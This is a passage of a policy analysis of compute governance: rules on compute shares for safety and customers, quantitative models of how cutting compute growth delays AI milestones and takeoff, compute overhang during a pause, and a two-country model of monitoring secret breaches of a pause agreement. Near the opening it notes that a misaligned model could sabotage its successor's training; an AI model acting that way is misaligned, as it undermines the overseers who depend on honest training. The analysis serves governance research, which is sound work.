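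The same proposal would limit which models may do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule restricts companies more when progress is faster. A nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the newest model's ability if that ability doubles every four months, and about one five-hundredth if it doubles every month. Because a new model could not help build its successor for nine months, the rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training.

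The auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research. Foreign rivals also pose a risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that slows down while a rival six months behind keeps racing. In this example, the rule about older models lowers the leader's risk of catastrophe but raises the world's. Most of the delay it causes comes late in the takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

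### Reserving compute for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project would also require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside customers and to safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%. At most 5% would then remain for everything that advances capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum. If a government required only the safety share, a company could take the compute from its customers and continue its capability research at full speed. Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In the model, every new capability arrives on its original date if the added safety compute comes from customers, and later if it comes from capability research.

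His model gives a rough idea of the delay. It starts from a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, the length of the takeoff in months is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x))

The table applies this formula to several shares. The last column assumes the company gets no new chips and that a takeoff at full speed would still last 18 months.

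| Share for capability research | Takeoff if compute doubles every six months | Takeoff if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 25 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 40 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 57 months |

A tenfold cut in the research share more than triples the length of the takeoff if the company's stock of chips is fixed. If the stock keeps growing, the same cut less than doubles it, because 5% of a large stock can be more than 50% of a small one. A limit on new chips therefore makes a limit on use much more effective, though it is weak by itself in a fast takeoff. The numbers depend on the assumed square-root relationship, and Gan presents his inputs as a scenario, not as estimates.

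The safety share is hard to verify because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company knows far better than a regulator which of the two it is pursuing. The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best code out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a minimum safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% if this worked. It assumes that the safety work would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would, which corresponds to the 10% row in the table.

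Earlier proposals were less demanding. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

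A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because the company could not train anything. It could still generate training data for later use, and its human researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The Institute for Progress prefers a conditional version, in which officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and encourage a company to move compute to customers or safety work only if it did such research. Progress under this rule could still be much faster than it is today.

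### Whether a software explosion makes compute governance useless

A software intelligence explosion would make sales limits and training thresholds mostly pointless. A company could get from an automated research staff to AI far beyond human experts before supply rules had much effect, and its new methods might then spread and make small clusters dangerous. Some people conclude that all compute rules would be pointless, but rules on how compute is used could still help.

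Such an explosion would probably begin at a company that governments already know, because only a few have both a frontier model and enough chips to run a large staff of AI researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government could cover a large part of the danger by inspecting one company. Inspection would help whether or not compute limits the speed of research, but the advantage may be brief. Most of the world's compute is outside the leading laboratories, and others could use it as soon as the new methods or models leaked.

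#### Fewer chips mean fewer AI researchers

Each copy of an AI researcher needs chips to run. In Tadepalli's model, the number of chips affects how long an explosion takes but not whether it happens, which depends on the returns to research. Once AI does nearly all the research and nothing else holds it back, halving the chips that run AI researchers doubles the time needed for each step, so a four-month takeoff would last eight months.

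The delay is smaller if researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the research staff raises the pace of progress by only 41%, halving it would stretch the four months to less than six. With a tenth of the chips, the same takeoff would last about 13 months with this much duplication and 40 months without any.

Tadepalli suggests a more precise target, the efficiency of the AI researchers themselves. At the central estimate in his model, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast other capabilities improved. Compute caps look badly suited to this, because six of the seven innovations that Barnett classifies as making computation more efficient took less than 10^22 FLOP to develop. Barnett's list concerns pre-training and Tadepalli's efficiency concerns running models, so the comparison is only tentative evidence for restricting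 the research itself instead.

#### A bottleneck would make experiment caps powerful

If research requires large experiments, a cap on experiment compute slows it directly, however many AI researchers the company runs. The earlier formula for research speed, which gives compute and labour equal weight, can illustrate how much this requirement matters when AI has multiplied research labour by 100 and a rule then cuts experiment compute to a tenth.

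| Elasticity between compute and labour | Speed with full experiment compute | Speed with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (compute is a bottleneck) | 3.9 times today's | 0.5 times today's |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 (labour easily replaces compute) | 35 times | 33 times |

If compute is a strong bottleneck, the cap would make progress slower than it is today despite the vastly larger staff, but if labour easily replaces compute, the cap would have almost no effect. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies gave one estimate near each end of this range, so we can't tell from current evidence which case is right. Davidson argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, which would also weaken the cap over time.

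The argument that compute is a bottleneck is therefore strongest where a software explosion is least likely. If research depends heavily on compute, capping experiments is effective, but progress would have slowed even without a cap. If labour can replace compute, an explosion is more plausible, and governments would have to limit the compute that runs the AI systems that do the research.

A government can act before the debate is settled by limiting all the compute a company uses for its own capability research. That limit would cover both running experiments and running AI researchers, so the company couldn't get around it by moving chips from one to the other. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares have this effect.

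Software progress would still weaken this kind of limit. If AI researchers became ten times as efficient, 5% of the company's chips could do the work that 50% did before. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the minimum shares as those models improve. In a takeoff lasting only a few months, each measurement and adjustment would have to take weeks at most.

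## What quantitative models predict if compute growth is cut

Limits on new chips and caps on their use both slow the growth of the compute available to AI developers. Several research groups have built models that can help estimate how much this would delay AI milestones. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about whether AI researchers could make up for missing chips.

Halving compute growth means halving the number of doublings per year. If a company's compute was growing fourfold a year (two doublings), it would instead grow twofold (one doubling). Taking away half of a company's chips once is milder. At fourfold growth, it would set the company back by only six months, while a lower growth rate would leave it further behind every year.

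### A model in which progress follows compute

The most direct answer comes from a November 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues, which forecasts AI's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of algorithms. If A rises from one to three, a training run achieves what used to take three times as much compute. The product A × C is called effective compute, and the first assumption is that the time horizon depends on nothing else:

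Y = F(A × C)

The second assumption is that experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

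growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If algorithms fall behind this pace, good ideas are relatively easy to find, so progress speeds up until algorithms catch up. This takes months if compute keeps growing at its current rate.

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

and if training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g,

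growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Compute therefore helps in two ways, through bigger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms. If γ is constant, so is the factor multiplying g, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened in this model if γ had been changing.

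The paper sets λ/β to about 0.95, so experiment compute matters almost as much as training compute. Under the same formula, a rule that halved the growth of training compute alone would slow the time horizon's growth by about a quarter.

A model that leaves out research labour rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only until such an explosion begins, if one ever does.

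### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on log scales. The lines for different training methods should have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. Over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

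The line flattened for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. After a correction for this, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation. The corrected γ is about 0.45, so doubling the time horizon takes roughly 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Some flattening remained even then. If it is real, each further doubling of the time horizon needs more compute than the last, and a compute slowdown delays progress more. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to week-long tasks in their forecast grew from two years to seven.

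The test supports a constant γ in two model families, but it doesn't establish that compute drove the progress. Compute, staff, data and experience all grew steadily over the same years, so a model based on any of them would fit about as well. Readers of the AI Futures Project's model, discussed below, debated this. One thought a straight-line trend over time would forecast better than a trend that bends with investment. Another replied with a 2013 study of 62 technologies, which found that cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did. Production had usually grown exponentially, so the two were hard to tell apart. A compute cut would separate the effect of compute from that of time, but nobody has yet observed a large one.

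### The forecast and what has happened since

To turn the formula into dates, Whitfill and colleagues forecast compute using OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows.

If compute growth were cut, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than under a simple extrapolation of the trend. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is shorter today, so it has more doublings left, and more of them fall in the years of slow growth.

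They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the spending projections are now more than a year old. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing quickly after 2028, most of the delay disappears. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect a slowdown anyway. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, however, concludes that compute growth can probably continue until 2030, and lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not.

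The time horizon has grown faster than the paper assumed. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and the AI Futures Project used about four in its April update. With the paper's values for γ and λ/β, a seven-month doubling time requires research compute to grow about 3.8x a year, which fits the historical record. A four-month doubling time would require more than 10x a year.

No public data shows growth that fast. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, and the world's stock of AI compute about 3.3x a year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Either some companies' experiment compute has grown much faster than outsiders can see, or something other than compute has contributed a lot.

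In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that progress had sped up because companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error after its main training run. They started from a low base, so they could increase this spending very quickly until reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. If he is right, progress will slow again even without rules. Another explanation is that AI now does part of the research, in which case the proportional model overstates how much a compute cut would slow progress.

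### The delay to month-long tasks

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, about as long as the longest tasks in METR's tests. To reach a working month, about 167 hours, the time horizon has to double 3.4 times. At one doubling every four months, this takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves and the proportional model holds, each doubling takes eight months, so reaching a working month takes 27 months, a delay of 13.5 months.

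In this model, the delay always equals the time left until the milestone, so the same rule would delay a milestone three years away by three years and one three months away by three months. A government that expects dangerous capabilities next year therefore gains little from slower compute growth, even if compute alone drives AI progress.

An appendix to the paper adds research labour. It treats research as a weighted combination of experiment compute and labour, in which more of one can always make up for less of the other. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to

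(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β) × α × growth of labour

where α is the weight on labour. Whitfill and colleagues set α to 0.67 and use the growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Staff numbers grow slowly compared with AI labour, so the table also includes faster growth rates. It assumes compute grows 4x a year before the cut and 2x after it, and the time horizon doubles every four months without a cut. The last column reverses the weights because the right weighting is unclear, as the forum summary of earlier work by Ho and Whitfill gave compute the larger share.

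| Growth of research labour, people and AI together | Delay, labour weight 0.67 | Delay, labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ignored (proportional model) | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 1.6x a year | 10 months | 12 months |
| 4x a year | 7 months | 10 months |
| 10x a year | 5 months | 8 months |
| 100x a year | 3 months | 6 months |

These figures assume that the cut does not slow the growth of labour. That is reasonable for human researchers, but AI researchers run on chips. Suppose labour grows 10x a year because the company has four times as many chips and uses each one 2.5 times as efficiently. If chips only double each year after the cut, labour grows 5x. With the larger labour weight, the delay is about nine and a half months instead of five. AI labour still shortens the delay, but by much less than in the table.

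### What other models say about compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, gives labour a larger role. It divides a company's compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI that writes code. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can complete. The model multiplies that number by "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). The result is better software, which combines with training compute to produce more capable AI. That AI then adds coding labour and improves research taste.

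In this model, the elasticity of substitution between coding labour and experiment compute is about 0.87, so there is a limit to how far extra coding labour can speed up research. Its builders are very unsure where that limit lies, and according to a commenter who discussed the model with them, their 90% interval for the maximum speedup is 2 to 201 times. Better research taste is a separate way to offset a shortage of compute, because it gets more out of each experiment.

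The post doesn't isolate the effect of halving compute growth, but the team's changes since its earlier model, from the time of *AI 2027*, give a rough guide. Lower forecasts of the leading company's compute and staff delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about one year, and including experiment compute as an input delayed it by about another. The first delay can't be converted into a delay per halving because it combines the slowdowns in compute and staff, and the post doesn't give the size of either.

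An exchange in the comments on the post gives better evidence about takeoff. A commenter changed a setting that governs how quickly the time horizon grows, and the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lengthened from 2.7 years to about 4.2. One of the model's builders guessed that the change lengthened takeoff by delaying its start, since compute growth in the model slows in later years. To test this, he used a different setting to produce nearly the same start date, around the beginning of 2040, and takeoff was just as long. He later added that another mechanism might contribute, but still thought compute growth mattered more.

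In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely and adds another way that compute can limit them. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates assume no deliberate cut to compute growth.

Older models also centred on compute. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate 100%. His best guess, in the abstract on Open Philanthropy's website, was that training AI at the 100% level takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI at the 20% level. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his central result as about three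 years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the 10,000-fold increase needed for that crossing takes four years. If 4x of this growth comes from compute and 2.5x from software, halving compute growth to 2x leaves 5x a year, and the crossing takes 5.7 years. Davidson's estimate is shorter than four years because his model includes feedback. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe how better AI attracts more investment and speeds up hardware research, both of which lead to more compute. A cap on compute would block both of these loops, so the effect in his model could be larger than in this calculation.

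Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. It first predicted human-level AI around 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. The project's own model uses the concept of effective compute from this line of work.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as given. Investors pay for compute, compute produces AI that can automate more work, and the extra output pays for more compute. The model also includes adjustment costs, which penalise investors for expanding too abruptly. According to the AI Futures Project, it predicts human-level AI in 2034 with its central settings.

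GATE's main result is very large investment in AI followed by faster economic growth, so in the model a cut to compute growth would have to override what investors want to do. Epoch AI offers an online version of GATE in which readers can change the settings, and Davidson's model has one too. These versions are more useful for testing a particular policy than either model's main forecast.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with fewer parts that treats compute and labour as joint inputs to software research. Compute becomes scarcer relative to labour in simulations where automation arrives quickly, while the ratio stays roughly constant in those where 99% automation comes only around 2034. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the predicted dates are later if software improvements get harder to find more quickly or if automation itself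 proceeds more slowly.

| Model | Where compute enters | Can labour replace compute? | What it implies about a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training and experiments | No, except in an appendix | Half the compute growth means half the progress |
| AI Futures Project | Training, experiments and running AI coders | Partly, and better research taste helps | About a year's delay from lower forecasts of compute and staff together |
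| Davidson, 2023 | Training, research and running AI workers | Partly, as AI automates more research tasks | Headline forecast assumes rising investment |
| GATE | Training and running AI workers, paid for by investors | Partly, as AI automates more tasks | Headline forecast assumes investors can buy what they want |
| Davidson and Houlden | Fixed stock | Yes | Progress probably still accelerates with no growth at all |

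### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which inputs matter. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit research, so their model can only predict that less compute means less progress. Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant and still estimate a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate. The estimates discussed earlier of how easily labour replaces compute are too uncertain to rule out either assumption.

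The models also differ in how much companies can adapt. The AI Futures Project's model keeps the split of compute between training, experiments and coding fixed. Asked in a comment why companies couldn't choose the best split, one of the builders replied that the team had run short of time and expected other issues to matter more. That may be right for most purposes, but a company that lost compute would surely change its priorities, so fixed shares probably exaggerate the effect of a cut. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, which was one of his reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than it predicts.

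The models also have different endpoints. A longer time horizon needs a better model, whereas Davidson also considered the year in which the world could run ten billion human-level AIs. At 10^15 operations a second each, this would take ten billion H100-equivalents, or about 500 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If the stock doubles every seven months and efficiency doesn't improve, reaching that number takes a little over five years. At half that growth rate, it takes more than ten. Software gains would shorten both figures, but a compute cut would still delay milestones that depend on large numbers of AI workers more than milestones that one good model can reach.

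Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts would be more useful to governments if they answered conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment strategies. They also want independent researchers to test influential compute-based models, as happens in climate science. Running all of these models with the same cut in compute growth and the same starting data would be an easy first step, and would show which differences in their predictions come from the models' structure rather than only from their inputs.

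### Later start or longer takeoff

A compute cut can delay a takeoff, lengthen it, or both. If progress depends on compute throughout, as in the proportional model, halving compute growth doubles both the time until takeoff and its duration. A takeoff that would have started in three years and lasted one would start in six and last two. One that would have started in six months and lasted three years would start in one year and last six, so most of the extra time would come during the takeoff.

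If software drives the takeoff, cutting compute growth slows progress mainly before AI automates software research. Tadepalli attributes 46% of past growth in the time horizon to software and 54% to compute. The following calculation assumes that a cut doesn't slow software research. Before AI automates that research, halving compute growth reduces the pace of progress by 27%. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that automation would make software progress eight times as fast. Total progress would then run at about 4.2 times its old pace without the cut and about 3.95 times with it, a difference of only 6%.

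Slower compute growth also leaves the company with fewer chips when the takeoff begins. In the worked example in which AI labour grew 10x a year and partly depended on chips, the cut meant that the company reached month-long tasks after 23 months instead of 13.5, with 3.8 times its original compute instead of 4.8 times. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeoff begins when the company reaches month-long tasks and would have lasted four months without the cut. With a fifth fewer chips to run AI researchers, it would last about five months if the researchers never duplicated each other's work, and about four and a half if they often did. The cut would delay the start by more than nine months and lengthen the takeoff by a few weeks.

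The AI Futures Project's simulations fall between these cases. After full automation of research, improvements in research taste alone produce ever faster progress in 38% of its runs. In the median run, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, so the takeoff also depends on growing compute and further automation of coding. In some runs, progress stops accelerating and the company can't reach superintelligence without more compute. Cutting compute growth would be most valuable in those runs, since it could add years between the first AI able to do research and a far more capable one.

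Kokotajlo's model predicts that a later start means a slower takeoff, but he is unsure of this. He suspects that takeoff would be faster on long timelines, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by the time somebody finds the right methods. This worry applies mainly to delays not caused by a chip shortage, such as a pause in research, during which chip supply can keep growing as fast as before. A cut in chip production would leave fewer chips to accumulate. These forecasts also follow a single leading developer. Delaying that company helps much less if a rival continues at full speed, as in Gan's model of agreements.

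## What happens when chips keep accumulating during a pause

A ban on training stronger AI wouldn't stop factories from making chips. The chips that pile up would form a compute overhang, which developers could use at once when the ban ends or somebody breaks it. If the world's stock of chips keeps doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year pause and about 380-fold during a five-year pause. A pause may therefore delay takeoff but make it faster once it starts.

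### The argument and its premises

The overhang argument needs four premises:

1. Companies keep buying chips while the rule holds back training.
2. The rule ends abruptly, or somebody evades it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the extra chips into more capable AI.
4. A late, sudden rise in capability is more dangerous than an earlier, steadier one.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) concentrates on the second and third. An overhang does no harm if the rule lasts and nobody can evade it. If the rule ends, developers might jump to where they would have been without it, or merely resume at their old pace. The outcome would probably fall between the two, because a training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10^27 the year before.

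The two-country model by Gan shows how large the effect could be if developers used every extra chip immediately. His takeoff runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. As in his earlier example of moving compute to safety research, it takes 18 months at full speed, and compute doubles every six months. After a pause of d months at the start, the takeoff lasts

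T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × 2^(−d/12)) months

| Length of pause | Growth in chips | Length of takeoff afterwards | End of takeoff, from the start of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months | Month 18 |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 11.2 months | Month 23 |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 6.5 months | Month 31 |
| 3 years | 64-fold | 3.6 months | Month 40 |
| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 1 month | Month 61 |

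A two-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about a year, because the takeoff is almost a year shorter. The takeoff lengths estimated for the longest pauses are too short to take literally, since companies would first have to learn to train models far larger than any they had trained before.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 forum post, distinguishes two conclusions that people often confuse: that a pause does more harm than good, and that it helps less than it seems to. The table supports the second conclusion, but the first also requires premise 4.

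### OpenAI's case for going early

OpenAI made the best-known use of this argument. Its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation. The copy on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that many at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. They expected takeoff to be slower if AGI arrived early, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". The statement also accepted that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

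*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a longer version of the case, adds that starting early leaves fewer years to prepare, even if it does slow takeoff. Starting early is therefore worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. The essay argues that it is, and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly increase the overhang.

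OpenAI's later conduct damaged its case. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised the company for trying to expand the supply of chips, whose scarcity was supposed to keep takeoff slow. In a later comment, the post's author put OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the original argument an excuse. OpenAI's inconsistency doesn't refute the argument, but the building boom weakens one of its premises. The world's stock of AI chips doubled every seven months, growing about thirtyfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, which leaves much less scarcity to slow a takeoff that starts now.

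### Whether chips would keep accumulating

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Drivers began setting records with jet engines in 1963, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite back to the old trend. Engine makers didn't depend on income from record-breaking cars, so the pause in land speed records didn't slow engine development.

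AI chips are different because AI companies are among their main buyers. A ban might also persuade investors and students that the field had no future, and some of them wouldn't return immediately after it ended. Bans also rarely end completely. After the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, scientists replaced it with strict guidelines, and regulation is still tighter than it was before.

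This evidence is weaker for a pause today than it was in 2023. The five leading laboratories use little more than a third of the world's AI compute, and part of that serves customers. If a pause left existing models on sale, demand from their users could keep chip sales growing, though probably more slowly than if investors expected better models. If the stock of chips doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow fourfold over two years, not sixteenfold.

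### Whether early progress would use up the overhang

The case for going early also assumes that rapid progress now would use up the room for a jump later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, explains when this would fail. Training compute grows through both higher spending and cheaper hardware until the leading company spends as much as it is willing to. After that, it grows only through cheaper hardware and slow economic growth. If AI that transforms the economy arrives after spending reaches this limit, earlier spending has removed the room for a jump. If it arrives before, companies can still increase their spending sharply at the critical moment, so going faster beforehand mostly makes that AI arrive sooner.

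Davidson's compute-based model of takeoff supports this. His central guess in 2023 was that training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 FLOP. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he also tried 10^31, which companies would reach much sooner. With this lower requirement, the model gave about a 40% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of cognitive work in under a year, and a 70% chance in under three.

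Spending on the largest training runs is still growing fast, so a milestone in 2027 would fall in the first phase, where the case for going early is weakest. If the milestone came in the 2040s, spending would probably have peaked and the case would be stronger. Gloor adds that limiting too late is worse than limiting too early, because a late limit can't undo the damage. An early one may do little harm, since the developers who evade it can't yet build anything catastrophic.

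*If Anyone Builds It* notes that an overhang can also exist without a pause, because the chips used to train a model can run copies of it once training ends.

### Whether the delay is worth the jump

In Gan's simulations, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe even though takeoff is faster afterward. The probability is 80% when both countries race, 27% with a 12-month joint pause in which safety research continues, and 7% with a 24-month one.

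The result follows largely from assuming that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it takes place, and that a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. But people who worry about an overhang think research is worth most when the most dangerous AI models are available to study. The model also assumes that the danger of training stronger AI depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how quickly, so a sudden jump is little more dangerous than a gradual rise of the same size. It leaves out the time governments and companies need to react.

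The simulated pause begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, so researchers would have strong models to study throughout. This partly answers the first worry, and a pause in 2023 would not have given researchers models that strong. The low figures also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish its takeoff makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

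### How growing compute shortens the response time

The same growth in chips affects an agreement long before it ends. Gan wrote his model to test agreements such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040.

One of his two countries leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap closes. The follower would therefore need 12 months, twice its lag, to catch a leader that stopped.

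Suppose both countries stop, and the follower secretly starts again some months later. The capability gap hasn't changed, but the follower's own research now runs on more chips, so it catches up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if it restarted immediately, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.74 months if it restarted after two. A government that tracked only the capability gap would miss this.

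A detection system can become too slow in the same way. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breach, the leader can respond in time to one that happens at the start of the pause. If the breach happens a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors discovered it.

Gan then asks how long both countries would choose to stay in the agreement. He gives each outcome a value for each country: 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. A cheat caught in time ends up in the open race. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

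3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring.

Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than the race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate is just enough to deter a breach when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length in month 18.9, and after that, the monitoring needed to deter a breach lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

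Deterrence here means only that cheating isn't worthwhile on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still succeeds 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, it succeeds about half the time under the most monitoring the countries would pay for. A government that wouldn't accept those odds needs much cheaper monitoring than the model assumes.

### Where the dates come from

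Gan took several of his targets from the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing American AI companies: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time. He fitted the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to the lag and catch-up time. He himself chose the six-month doubling time for compute, the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring. The targets are judgements, and he says no evidence guides the values he gave the outcomes. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than any of the dates.

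| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Agreement also requires matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting after a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Follower relies less on diffusion (61% of its initial progress, not 81%) | 8.0 |
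| Follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't use diffusion | Never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months but would end at month 31.8, before the follower could catch up. If the follower must match the leader's safety research while both comply, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and be less tempted to breach the agreement.

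A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the original follower. An agreement between the two could never start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost. Today's Chinese developers look more like the original follower, since they have a similar lag but far less compute than the American leaders. Years of unrestricted chip production in China could change that.

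The agreement can also fail because a race is too dangerous. The values above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. With the 80% from Gan's simulation, a leader that discovers a breach would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

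The clock also depends on what a country gains by cheating. In the original example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first. The shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for cyber attacks.

### Limits on training, on chips, or on a schedule

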